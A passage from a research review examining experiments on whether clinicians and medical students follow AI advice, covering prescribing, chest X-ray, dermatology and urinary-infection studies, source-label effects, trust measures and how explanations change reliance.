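Ability, believed score, year of study and trust in AI all predict following AI advice on the adjusted measure, but none does on the main measure. Wang and colleagues interpret the adjusted results as a sign of who is averse to AI. They link the result on ability to earlier evidence that experts are more averse to algorithms than laypeople, and the result on believed score to evidence that overconfident people are also more averse. The second link makes some sense because the regression holds the actual practice score constant, so it compares students who did equally well but rate their own performance differently.

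But the last column suggests another explanation. For ability, believed score and year of study, nearly all of the estimate on the adjusted measure comes from affirmations. Students in later years, for example, had more answers that already contained the AI's drug and that they left unchanged. They probably knew more pharmacology than ten practice questions could detect. Some students who believed they had done well may also have known more than their practice score showed.

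The most striking estimate is for trust, where one extra point was associated with a switch rate 8.6 points higher. Students rejected the AI's drug in only 3.5% of decisions, so never rejecting it could raise a student's switch rate by only 3.5 points. Most of the 8.6 points must therefore have another explanation. Perhaps students who trusted AI knew less and so started further from its advice, or were more willing to drop a second drug when the AI recommended only one. The second would be a real effect of trust on behaviour, but the regressions can't separate it from the first.

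The researchers also measured trust with a questionnaire after the prescribing task. They asked students, for instance, whether AI gives accurate results and whether they would use it if a hospital introduced it. By then each student had read 20 of the AI's explanations, and a student who had just changed a dozen answers because of them might well report more trust. Following the advice may therefore have increased students' trust, rather than trust leading them to follow the advice.

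Specialty is the only personal characteristic in the table with a significant estimate on the main measure. Students in surgery kept an answer without the AI's drug more often than students in internal medicine, by 3.6 percentage points, which is large compared with the average of 3.5%. On the adjusted measure the difference is larger but significant only at the 10% level. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who trust their own intuition may be drawn to surgery, and they call for further tests. Only about 22 of the 120 students were in surgery. Over their 440 decisions, 3.6 points is roughly 16 answers, which could have come from one or two students who repeatedly kept their own answers.

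Progressive pay also raised the main measure. Wang and colleagues attribute this to affirmations, which is plausible because a student who names two of the five drugs is more likely to include the AI's. Under progressive pay, 58% of first answers contained two drugs, compared with 24% under flat pay. The regressions without personal characteristics fit this explanation, because in them progressive pay raises the main measure by 2.4 points and lowers the adjusted one by 1.2. But when those characteristics are included, both estimates are positive, and the adjusted one is too imprecise to conclude much from.

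All these comparisons are exploratory. When Wang and colleagues registered the experiment in April 2024, they listed overtreatment and accuracy as the primary outcomes and planned to use the students' characteristics as control variables. The full regression includes about fifteen characteristics, so one or two could easily look significant by chance.

### Are able students averse to AI?

Suppose two students each switch to the AI's answer in 90% of the cases where their first answer differs from it. One is good at prescribing and first agrees with the AI in 80 of 100 cases, while the other first agrees in 40. For simplicity, assume they choose one drug per case and never change an answer that matches the AI's.

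| | Abler student | Weaker student |
|---|---|---|
| First choices that match the advice | 80 | 40 |
| Disagreements | 20 | 60 |
| Switches to the advice | 18 | 54 |
| Main measure | 98% | 94% |
| Adjusted measure (switch rate) | 18% | 54% |
| Disagreement switch rate | 90% | 90% |

The two students are equally willing to take advice, but the weaker one seems three times as willing on the adjusted measure because the abler one had fewer answers to change. In a regression across many such students, higher ability would strongly predict a lower switch rate, even if no student were averse to advice.

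Other results from the experiment suggest that this happened in Wuhan. The advice raised accuracy more among students with low practice scores and students in earlier years, which is what we would expect if they had more wrong answers to correct. Students with high practice scores also gave fewer two-drug answers, so they had fewer surplus drugs to drop.

But the example doesn't fit the data perfectly. Able students scored slightly lower than the others on the main measure, though not significantly so. If they had been just as willing to switch, they should have scored slightly higher, like the abler student with 98%. Their lower score suggests they rejected the advice a little more often when they disagreed with it.

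In the regressions that hold only the pay scheme constant, a student who got four practice questions right would switch to the AI's drug in roughly 57% of decisions and reject it in 3%. A student who got seven right would switch in about 38% and reject it in 4%. Counting only the decisions in which they switched or rejected the drug, the first student would follow the advice about 95% of the time and the second about 90%.

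These two students' switch rates differ by 19 points. About 17 points come from the better student having less to change, and about two from that student being less willing to change. These figures are approximate, especially the rejection rates, but only a large error would make unwillingness the main cause of the gap.

Wang and colleagues could test this by running the regression only on the roughly 900 decisions in which the student's first choice left out the AI's drug. If ability still predicted less switching, able students were harder to persuade; otherwise, their low switch rate would be entirely a result of having agreed with the AI more often at the start. The same regression would show whether trust, confidence and year of study matter when students disagree with the AI.

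The main measure can't replace this test because it has almost no room to vary. The average is already 97%, and students rejected the AI's advice in only 3.5% of decisions, which is about 84 answers, or fewer than one per student. With so few rejections, real differences between students could easily go undetected, so the main measure doesn't show that ability, trust and confidence have no effect. A regression on disagreements would use the same 84 rejections, but it would at least compare them with the number of times each student had the chance to reject the advice.

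Even if able students did turn out to switch less when they disagreed with the AI, they might have good reason. Suppose that students' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and take only the disagreements in which one of the two is right. A student who gets 40% of questions right would be right in about 19% of those disagreements, and a student who gets 70% right would be right in about 45%. The second student should think harder before switching, and may sometimes know that the AI has made a mistake. To tell good judgement from aversion, a study would also have to separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong.

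The experiment also had no human adviser. Wang and colleagues did not show any students the same recommendations under a senior doctor's name, so a student who kept their own answer may have been reluctant to take anyone's advice.

### The experiment with practising physicians

Wang and colleagues published a later version of the study in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2025. Its main sample is 196 practising physicians from a hospital in Wuhan. Under the study's plan, registered in July 2024, physicians in each of the three pay schemes either saw the AI's advice or worked without it. Each answered 20 questions in their own specialty and 20 in one the computer picked at random.

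The advice made physicians 25.7 to 28.4 percentage points more likely to choose the recommended drug, depending on the pay scheme. It also made them 9.8 to 13.3 points more likely to choose the correct drug and reduced unnecessary prescribing.

The estimate of 25.7 to 28.4 points compares physicians with and without advice, so it leaves out affirmations. The comparable figure for the students is 34.3 points, the rise in the share of answers that included the AI's drug, from 62.3% of their first answers to 96.6% of their second.

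Physicians may have been as willing as students to take advice, even though it had a smaller effect on their answers. If 60% of physicians' answers would have included the AI's drug without advice, a rise of 27 points means the advice changed about 68% of the remaining answers. If the starting point was 70%, it changed 90% of them, about the same as among the students. The designs also differ, since only the students had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

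The advice had a stronger effect in fields that physicians knew less well, which raises the same question as the students' ability. Physicians may have trusted the AI more in those fields, or they may have been less likely to pick its drug unaided, which left more answers for the advice to change. To find out, one would have to divide the effect in each field by the share of answers that would have differed from the AI's without the advice.

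The physician experiment can't confirm the preprint's findings on ability, confidence and trust in their original form, because the physicians made no first choice. Researchers could still test whether the advice had a larger effect on, for example, physicians who trust AI than on those who don't, but they would need many physicians in each group. A second student experiment, which Wang and colleagues registered in February 2025, has the same limitation, because students saw the advice before choosing on half of the questions and had no advice on the other half. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, did collect first answers by having students divide 100 percentage points among the five drugs both before and after the advice.

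## Do clinicians discount advice because it comes from an AI?

The Wuhan experiment had no human adviser, so it could not separate distrust of AI from reluctance to take anyone's advice. Researchers can separate the two with the method of Logg and colleagues, by giving clinicians identical advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a person. The clinical experiments below had mixed results on whether clinicians think less of advice labeled as coming from an AI, and none shows that clinicians follow it less.

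### Why the advice has to stay the same

An adoption rate can show aversion to AI only when compared with how often clinicians would accept the same advice from a human. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of those. That rate would indicate aversion if they would have accepted the same diagnoses from an ear specialist 95% of the time, or algorithm appreciation if they would have accepted only 60%. Either could be true, because no clinician received advice presented as a specialist's.

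Comparing how clinicians respond to real advice from an AI and from a colleague doesn't show whether they discount advice because it comes from an AI, since the AI and the colleague may recommend different things. In the intensive care experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, for example, doctors who saw an AI's doses saw different numbers from doctors who saw colleagues' doses.

Other experiments vary something other than the source of the advice. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, gave 420 US physicians descriptions of patients and varied whether an AI tool advised on a prescription or a referral, how much they told the physicians about the tool, and whether the tool recommended treatment. Yang, Dai and colleagues, in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians to judge a fictional physician who used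 generative AI as a main tool, used it to check decisions, or didn't use it. These designs can show when physicians have confidence in an AI tool, or what clinicians think of colleagues who use one, but not whether physicians would have valued the same advice more from a person.

When researchers assign source labels at random, affirmations (cases where the doctor would have reached the advised diagnosis anyway) no longer bias the comparison, because they are about equally common in both groups. But they can still hide an effect. Suppose doctors would reach the advised diagnosis unaided in 70% of cases. In the other 30%, they switch to it 60% of the time when it is labeled as a colleague's and 40% of the time when it is labeled as an AI's. Their final diagnoses then match the advice in 88% of cases with the colleague label and 82% with the AI label. The 20-point gap in willingness to switch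 becomes a six-point gap in final diagnoses, which would be easy to miss in a small experiment.

A label may also change how good clinicians believe the advice is. A doctor who knows only that one diagnosis came from "an AI" and another from "an experienced specialist" might reasonably expect the specialist to be right more often. To test for aversion beyond such expectations, researchers have to describe the two sources as equally accurate.

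### The chest X-ray experiment

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and colleagues recruited 265 physicians in the United States and Canada. There were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

Each physician diagnosed eight patients online, using a chest X-ray, a short history and advice that consisted of findings and a diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice. It was right for six patients and wrong for two, and the researchers randomly varied which two. They told some physicians that all the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing on par with experts in the field.

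For each case, physicians answered four questions on a seven-point scale: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful they found them, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The researchers combined the answers into a rating of the advice's quality.

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI (a coefficient of 0.53, p = 0.001). Among internal and emergency physicians, the gap was 0.22 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.165). The researchers conclude that only the physicians with high task expertise showed algorithm aversion.

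The experiment shows that radiologists gave the AI lower ratings, but it doesn't show that they are more averse to AI than other physicians are. The rating gaps in the two groups differ by 0.31 points, and the standard errors in the paper imply that a difference this large would arise by chance about 16% of the time even if the label affected both groups equally.

Whether advice was labeled as coming from an AI mattered less to radiologists than the quality of the advice. They rated wrong advice one point lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower.

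### Did the label change diagnoses?

The source label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy among radiologists (p = 0.183) or the other physicians (p = 0.081), but these estimates are imprecise. For radiologists, the data are compatible both with no effect and with one label doubling the odds of a correct diagnosis.

The way the researchers scored accuracy also makes it an awkward measure of aversion here. Physicians said whether they agreed with the advised diagnosis. Agreeing with correct advice counted as correct, and so did disagreeing with wrong advice, whatever diagnosis the physician offered instead. A physician who distrusted the AI and rejected its advice more often would therefore score lower when the advice was right and higher when it was wrong. These two effects could partly cancel out in the overall score.

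The label's effect on accuracy did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, either for radiologists (p = 0.394) or for the other physicians (p = 0.105). This is the best evidence in the experiment that physicians did not reject advice because of the AI label, but with only two pieces of wrong advice per physician, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

Physicians in both groups often accepted wrong advice under either label. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of internal and emergency physicians accepted it in both cases, while 28% and 17%, respectively, rejected it in both. Some who accepted it might have made the same mistake unaided, since physicians saw the advice before making their own diagnosis.

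Radiologists rated the AI lower than Dr Johnson but followed its advice as often. The researchers suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the ratings did not reflect what radiologists thought, perhaps because they gave answers they considered socially acceptable. The rating also covers more than the case at hand, so a radiologist who agrees that a patient has a collapsed lung could still rate the AI lower because they don't want to consult one in future.

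### The follow-up with annotated X-rays

Two years later, the same group ran a similar experiment with 223 physicians, 106 of them radiologists. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) used the same materials and the same two source labels, but this time all the advice was right. In half of each physician's cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the abnormality behind the diagnosis. The analysis covers six of the eight cases because one X-ray showed no abnormality to point to and a technical problem removed the arrows from another.

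The AI's advice no longer received lower ratings. Across all physicians, the label changed the rating by 0.03 points (p = 0.771), and radiologists rated the AI's advice 0.02 points higher than the human's. According to the paper's abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but these results show no meaningful difference in either direction.

Physicians' diagnoses were more accurate when the advice carried the AI label. All the advice was right, so a correct diagnosis matched the advice, and the higher accuracy suggests algorithm appreciation in behaviour. For X-rays without arrows, the AI label roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis (odds ratio 2.10, p = 0.007). For X-rays with arrows, the estimated increase in the odds from the same model was only about 20%. In the simple averages, accuracy with the AI label was only about three percentage points higher among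 radiologists and four points higher among the other physicians, and neither difference was significant by itself.

Radiologists were also more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. In the statistical model covering both groups, the increase was 0.19 points and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may think an AI examines an image differently from a person, and so treat its agreement as better confirmation.

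The arrows helped internal and emergency physicians most, raising their accuracy by nearly six percentage points. When their advice had arrows and an AI label, these physicians were right 87% of the time, close to the 88% that radiologists achieved with advice from Dr Johnson without arrows.

Only the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI lower, and Gaube and colleagues think the wrong advice in that experiment may explain why. The only condition the two experiments share is correct advice without arrows, and the average ratings there fit this explanation.

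| Label on right advice without arrows | First experiment, which also included wrong advice | Follow-up, with only right advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| Experienced radiologist | 5.28 | 5.26 |

Physicians who also saw wrong advice gave the AI lower ratings even when it was right, but they did not lower their ratings of Dr Johnson. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people similarly lost confidence in algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. However, physicians were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, and those in the follow-up had more experience, averaging about ten years compared with six.

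The first experiment's data could better test whether errors caused the aversion. Its cases appeared in random order, so some physicians saw wrong advice early and others late. If errors were the cause, ratings of the AI's correct advice should fall after the first wrong case, and fall further than ratings of Dr Johnson's correct advice. Physicians were not told which advice was wrong, so the drop should also be larger among those who noticed the error.

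### Two results from 2026

Newer studies also conflict. Spatscheck, Airich and Wirsing (2026), in *Why Clinicians Still Trust Humans Over (Gen)AI Systems*, asked clinicians to evaluate diagnostic advice in written cases. The study attributed the advice to a human expert, a rule-based AI or a generative AI, and varied the source's stated confidence in the diagnosis. In the preliminary results, clinicians rated identical advice as more trustworthy and more competent when told it came from a human.

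Clinicians treated the two kinds of AI alike, and the stated confidence had no effect on trust, perceived competence or willingness to use the advice. Spatscheck and colleagues infer that clinicians react simply to the fact that advice comes from an AI. But clinicians also rated the AI systems as less competent, so they may have discounted the advice because they assumed both systems make more mistakes than a human expert. An experiment that gave all three sources the same record of accuracy could distinguish between these explanations.

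The other study randomised internal medicine faculty and found that they rated AI consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, according to an October news report, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026). The physicians also adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from AI or from a human specialist.

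The adoption result is valuable because it shows what physicians chose to do with the advice as well as what they thought of it. Its strength as evidence against aversion depends on the number of physicians and the precision of the comparison. In a small sample, two adoption rates can be nearly identical even when a real difference exists, and affirmations would make them more alike.

### Slower decisions without different ones

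A label might slow a decision without changing it. In the first experiment by van Maanen and colleagues, for example, laypeople looking for fractures took slightly longer over an AI's advice than over other participants' advice. Few people would probably consider other participants experts on X-rays, so in a second experiment the researchers told another 46 laypeople that the human advice came from trained radiologists.

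Participants again took longer when the advice carried the AI label, by 47 milliseconds. This time they also accepted correct advice that a bone was not broken slightly less often from the AI (88%) than from the radiologists (92%). For X-rays that did show a fracture, the label made no significant difference.

To explain the delay, van Maanen and colleagues used a model that treats a decision as a race. Evidence for agreeing with the advice and evidence for disagreeing build up separately, and whichever reaches its threshold first determines the answer. Within this model, an AI label could produce aversion in several ways:

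- Evidence could build up at a different rate because people consider the AI's advice less informative.
- People could start out closer to disagreeing with an AI than with a person.
- People could set higher thresholds, so that they need more evidence before giving either answer.

These possibilities predict different combinations of answers and response times, which the researchers compared with the data. In the first experiment, the best-fitting model had higher thresholds for AI advice, with evidence accumulating at the same rate for both sources. This fits the researchers' interpretation of the delay as extra caution. Someone who needs more evidence before accepting or rejecting advice will respond more slowly, but won't necessarily reject it more often.

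The second experiment supports this less firmly. The researchers made four comparisons, covering thresholds for agreeing and disagreeing with right and wrong advice. In the first experiment, the probability that the threshold was higher for the AI was between 82% and 99% in all four. In the second, it was between 70% and 83% in three and only 31% in the fourth.

The effect was also small compared with people's general tendency to agree with advice, which was five to thirty times as large. The researchers did not check whether participants believed the labels, and any who didn't would have made the effect look smaller.

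The participants were laypeople prompted to answer quickly, so we can infer little from a delay of a twentieth of a second about a doctor who spends several minutes on a case. Source-label experiments with clinicians could still look for such effects by recording how long the clinicians take and whether they look at the scan again.

### What could explain the conflict?

The results from clinicians conflict mainly on ratings.

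| Experiment | Clinicians | Ratings with an AI label | Decisions with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do as AI say* | Radiologists | Lower | No significant difference |
| *Do as AI say* | Internal and emergency physicians | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gaube and colleagues | Both groups | No significant difference | Followed right advice more often |
| Spatscheck and colleagues | Clinicians judging written cases | Lower | Measured willingness to use the advice, not decisions |
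| *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* | Internal medicine faculty | About equal | About equal |

Clinicians may express doubts about AI but follow its advice anyway. Experiments that record ratings and decisions from the same people can test this. The radiologists in the first X-ray experiment fit the pattern, and laypeople fit it to some extent. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people judged health advice that supposedly came from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible they found the advice, but only about 1% in whether they thought the person in the scenario should take it.

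In another study of laypeople, however, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that labelling identical medical advice as coming from AI made it seem less reliable and less empathetic, and made people less willing to follow it. Empathy probably matters more to a patient than to a doctor who wants a second opinion on a scan. A gap between ratings and behaviour also can't explain why the clinicians studied by Spatscheck and colleagues rated AI advice lower while the internal medicine faculty did not, because both results are about ratings.

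The type of AI is also a weak explanation. Spatscheck and colleagues varied it within one experiment and found that clinicians responded to rule-based and generative systems in the same way. The form of the advice may still matter. For example, a physician can check the reasoning in a detailed written consultation but may have to take a bare diagnosis on trust.

Physicians have become much more familiar with AI since the first X-ray experiment. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of responding physicians used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Familiarity might have reduced aversion, but no experiment separates its effect from other changes between years, and the two results from 2026 still conflict. Physicians reported using AI mostly for documentation and summaries, which may do little to change their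 view of an AI's diagnoses.

Specialty fits the results somewhat better. The internal medicine faculty gave AI and human advice similar ratings, as did the internal medicine and emergency physicians in both X-ray experiments. But radiologists marked the AI down only in the first experiment, so specialty can't be the whole explanation. Researchers also can't assign doctors to specialties at random, and radiologists differ from internists in skill at reading X-rays, in how much AI they have encountered at work, and perhaps in how much of their own job they think AI could do.

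Visible errors are a more promising explanation, because they would account for the change between the two X-ray experiments. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning both the source label and whether physicians see any wrong advice. This would show whether physicians lose more trust in an AI than in a colleague after the same mistake, and whether they become less likely to follow the AI's next recommendation.

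None of the study designs can isolate how stakes affect physicians' response to AI advice. In both X-ray experiments, physicians knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, and the reward was entry in a raffle. A doctor who would have to explain a missed tumour might prefer advice labelled as a colleague's, or might be equally careful with advice from either source. Testing this would require giving physicians the same advice with the same labels in decisions that have different consequences for them or the patient.

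## Does trust in AI predict whether clinicians follow it?

Clinicians who say they trust an AI system follow its advice somewhat more often, but the link is weak. Researchers usually ask about trust after clinicians have used the system, so the link may partly reflect the effect of following the advice on trust. Explanations and accuracy figures can change how much people follow an AI without clearly changing the trust they report.

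### When do researchers ask about trust?

"Trust in AI" can refer to several attitudes. One is a doctor's general outlook on technology, which exists before an experiment and probably changes little during it. Another is the expectation that a particular system will give good advice, which a doctor may form before using it, for instance by reading about its accuracy. A third is the trust a doctor reports after working with the system.

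Trust that clinicians report after using the AI is the hardest to interpret, because following the advice may have raised their trust, as may have happened in the Wuhan prescribing experiment. A doctor whose own first diagnosis matched the AI's in most cases will also probably think the system is good, and will have a high agreement rate even if the advice never changed their mind.

### Trust and reliance among dermatologists

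Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists about their general trust in technology and their trust in an AI they had just used. They recruited most of the dermatologists in 2023 through a single email to members of Germany's professional association. Participants had 15 years of experience on average and received no payment.

Each dermatologist looked at 24 images of skin lesions and rated them on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers simulated the AI, told the dermatologists it was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five randomly chosen lesions.

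On average, dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's advice, and their accuracy rose from 64% to just 65%. Copying the AI every time would have given them 79%. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance of 86%.

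The dermatologists came close to ignoring the AI completely. They corrected a mistake in only 10% of the cases where the AI could have helped, and gave up a correct answer in 14% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Keeping their correct answer in 86% of cases when the AI was wrong therefore does not show that they could recognise bad advice.

The scoring also made it easier to lose a correct answer than to gain one. A rating counted as correct if it was 40 or lower for a benign lesion, or 61 or higher for a malignant one. Ratings in between always counted as wrong. If the AI correctly rates a malignant lesion 80, a dermatologist who moves from 30 to 55 has gone halfway to the advice but is still marked wrong. If the AI wrongly rates a benign lesion 80, a dermatologist who moves only from 35 to 45 loses a correct answer.

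After the 24 lesions, the dermatologists rated statements such as "I believe in the system" on a five-point scale. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 5 percentage points more relative AI reliance and 7 points less relative self-reliance. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were thus more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. If trust caused these differences, an extra point would have raised overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point, and only because the AI could correct more of the dermatologists' mistakes than it could mislead them out of correct answers.

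The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in relative AI reliance and 21% of the variation in relative self-reliance. These figures appear to be correlations (0.24 and 0.21) that the researchers forgot to square. The paper's test statistics imply about 6% and 4%, in line with the 5.8% it reports for weight of advice. Other factors must then account for nearly all of the difference between dermatologists who followed the AI and those who did not.

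General trust in technology, which Küper and colleagues measured with statements such as "Technology is reliable", also predicted reliance. They conclude that people who trust technology in general come to trust the particular AI system and therefore follow its advice. But the dermatologists answered both questionnaires after rating the lesions, so the data would look much the same if people who trust technology followed the advice more readily and then reported more trust in the AI because they had followed it.

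Enjoying technology, feeling in control of it, and enjoying difficult thinking did not predict trust or reliance. Dermatologists with more years of experience reported less trust and relied on the AI less. The researchers had planned to test all these factors in one model, but it fitted the data poorly, so they tested each separately. The results don't show which factors would still predict trust or reliance with the others held constant.

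### What students expected and how far they moved

Khanna and colleagues based their main measures of trust on paid decisions rather than questionnaires. In their study, 257 medical students each chose drugs for 15 patients, making 3,855 decisions in total. For each patient, the student divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, predicted how much surer they would be after seeing GPT-4o's advice, and then saw the advice and divided the points again. Half of the students also received an explanation with the advice.

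To measure sureness, the researchers squared the five probabilities and added them up. A student who puts 60% on one drug and 10% on each of the others scores 0.40, and a student who is certain scores 1. Expected trust is the share of the distance to certainty that the student expects the advice to cover:

expected trust = (predicted score − first score) / (1 − first score)

If the student with 0.40 predicts a score of 0.85, expected trust is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Average expected trust was between 0.75 and 0.82, so students expected the advice to settle most of their doubts. It was about three points higher among those who were going to receive explanations, a difference barely distinguishable from zero.

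Students made each prediction before seeing the advice on that patient, but they had already used the AI by the time they made every prediction after the first. The payment may also have tied expectations to behaviour, because students earned up to two yuan for predicting their final score accurately and so had a reason to make their final answer fit the prediction.

The second measure works backwards from the change in belief. By Bayes' rule, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, advice from an AI with accuracy *m* should change the odds on the recommended drug as follows:

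odds after = odds before × 4*m* / (1 − *m*)

The formula includes a 4 because the researchers assume that when the AI errs, it is equally likely to name any of the four wrong drugs. If the AI is 73% accurate, the odds should rise about elevenfold, which takes a student from 30% to 82%. A student who goes above 82% is acting as if the AI were more than 73% accurate. The table applies the formula to students who all start at 30%.

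| Final probability on the AI's drug | Accuracy the student seems to attribute to the AI |
|---|---|
| 60% | 47% |
| 82% | 73% |
| 85% | 77% |
| 95% | 92% |

The paper gives the third case as an example but puts the implied accuracy at about 85%, which does not follow from its formula.

Unlike a switch rate, this measure can show how much the AI's advice influenced a student who already favoured the drug it recommended, because the student may become more confident in that drug.

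The AI was 73% accurate. With explanations, students updated as if it were 88.2% accurate when its advice was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%. Explanations therefore account for only about four points of the 15-point excess on correct advice, though Khanna and colleagues treat the excess over 73% in both cases as over-reliance caused by explanations.

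Some of the excess may not be misplaced trust. Students were told only that the AI was more than 70% accurate, so assuming 80% was consistent with the instructions. An explanation can also remind a student of a relevant medical fact, which is a good reason to become more confident however accurate the AI is, but the formula attributes every change of belief to the AI's accuracy.

### What explanations did to the decisions

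Explanations made correct advice more useful and wrong advice more harmful. The table shows the average final probability that students assigned to the correct drug, grouped by whether their first choice was right.

| First choice | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |
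| Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations raised accuracy most among students who began with the wrong drug and received correct advice. They lowered it most, by 14 points, among students who began with the right drug and received wrong advice. Overall, explanations still raised accuracy by 3.3 points because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong.

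Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a similar pattern among radiologists and other physicians. The study compared local explanations, about the particular image, with global ones, about how the AI works more generally. Physicians given local explanations were more accurate than those given global ones when the AI was right (92.8% against 85.3%) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (23.6% against 26.1%). One of the researchers said that physicians given local explanations tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was correct. Trust here is closer to relying on the AI's advice than to holding an attitude about it.

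Khanna and colleagues also varied the form of the advice, which gives a rough test of whether expectations predict behaviour. Some students saw one recommended drug, while others saw two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was right and gave no explanation, students expected more from a single recommendation (0.86 against 0.71) and acted as if it were more accurate (90% against 78%).

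When the advice was wrong and had an explanation, students' expectations did not match their behaviour. They again expected less from the probabilities (0.69 against 0.86), but both groups then updated their beliefs as if the AI were about 80% accurate. These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether a trusting student moves further than a doubtful one. Testing that would require comparing each student's expectation with that student's later change of belief.

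### Sceptical doctors in Denmark

Practising doctors may give an AI too little weight, unlike the students, who gave it too much. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians using written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection, received a test result, and estimated it again. For some, the result came from a urine dipstick, a test they used routinely. For others, it came from a hypothetical AI tool with the same accuracy.

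The physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it. They were more likely to ignore it if they were sceptical of the tool or worried about its opacity, and more likely to use it if they recognised that it used more data than they had. In one respect this is better evidence about trust than the dermatologists' questionnaire, because the physicians' views were about specific features of the tool, not just general belief in it. But if they gave these views after the cases, some may have been justifying what they had just done.

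Records linked to the survey suggest that familiarity with technology is part of the explanation. Physicians who ignored the AI worked in clinics that used less technology, but otherwise practised and prescribed similarly to other physicians.

Distrust alone does not explain how the other physicians used the tool. The dipstick and the AI were both better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one. Huang and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 58% for the relevant dipstick test, so a positive result should raise a 50% probability of infection to about 66%, and a negative one should lower it to about 25%. Physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick, but those who used the AI responded about correctly to its positive results and too little to its negative ones.

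Physicians prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after an equally informative negative dipstick. They seem to have learned how to interpret a dipstick but not yet how to interpret the AI. If they had simply distrusted the AI, they should have responded less to both its positive and negative results.

### Does stated trust change when behaviour does?

If trust drives reliance, something that makes people follow an AI more should usually make them report more trust as well. *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 28 health workers recruited online, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each estimated the chance that a patient would soon have a heart attack, saw an AI's prediction and estimated it again. They did this for two similar patients, one with the prediction alone and the other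 with an added explanation that highlighted the past diagnoses behind it.

Without an explanation, the median weight of advice was zero, so at least half of the participants did not shift toward the advice at all. With an explanation, the median was 0.31. Yet stated trust in the two versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.881). The explanation influenced participants even though many of them disliked it, and one doctor said that it made the decision "a lengthy and arduous process".

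The experiment is too small to show that trust stayed exactly the same, and each participant gave only one pair of estimates per version. The AI predicted a heart attack every time and was always right, so giving its advice more weight improved the estimates. The experiment cannot show how the same explanation would affect estimates when the prediction is wrong. Panigutti and colleagues also ignored the direction of each change when they calculated weight of advice, so a participant who moved away from the advice would count as having taken some of it.

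Results from the larger sample of Wuhan students support the same conclusion. Khanna and colleagues asked the students about their trust in AI after the last case and used the answers to check that the groups were alike to begin with. Average trust among students who saw a single recommendation was 3.93 without explanations and 3.94 with them. Among those who saw probabilities, it was 3.82 and 3.73. Explanations changed what students decided but had no clear effect on the trust they reported afterwards.

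### Showing how the AI did on similar cases

Information about an AI's accuracy can also change reliance without changing stated trust. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) applies results from 272 non-clinicians to physicians and recommends that clinical systems show how well the AI did on similar past cases. The data appear to come from an experiment in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), where 272 American adults recruited online guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year.

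Participants working alone were right 78% of the time. Those who saw predictions from an AI that was 80% accurate scored 79%. Telling them the AI's overall accuracy as well made no significant difference. Those who saw its accuracy on similar people scored 81.5%, and those who saw its confidence in each prediction scored 82.5%, both significantly better than participants working alone.

The two kinds of information helped only when they were a good guide to whether the AI was right. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose these cases so that the displayed figure was low for four of them, which warned participants, and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who saw the AI's accuracy on similar people had 45% lower odds of following its mistakes when the figure was low, but nearly 90% higher odds when it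 was high.

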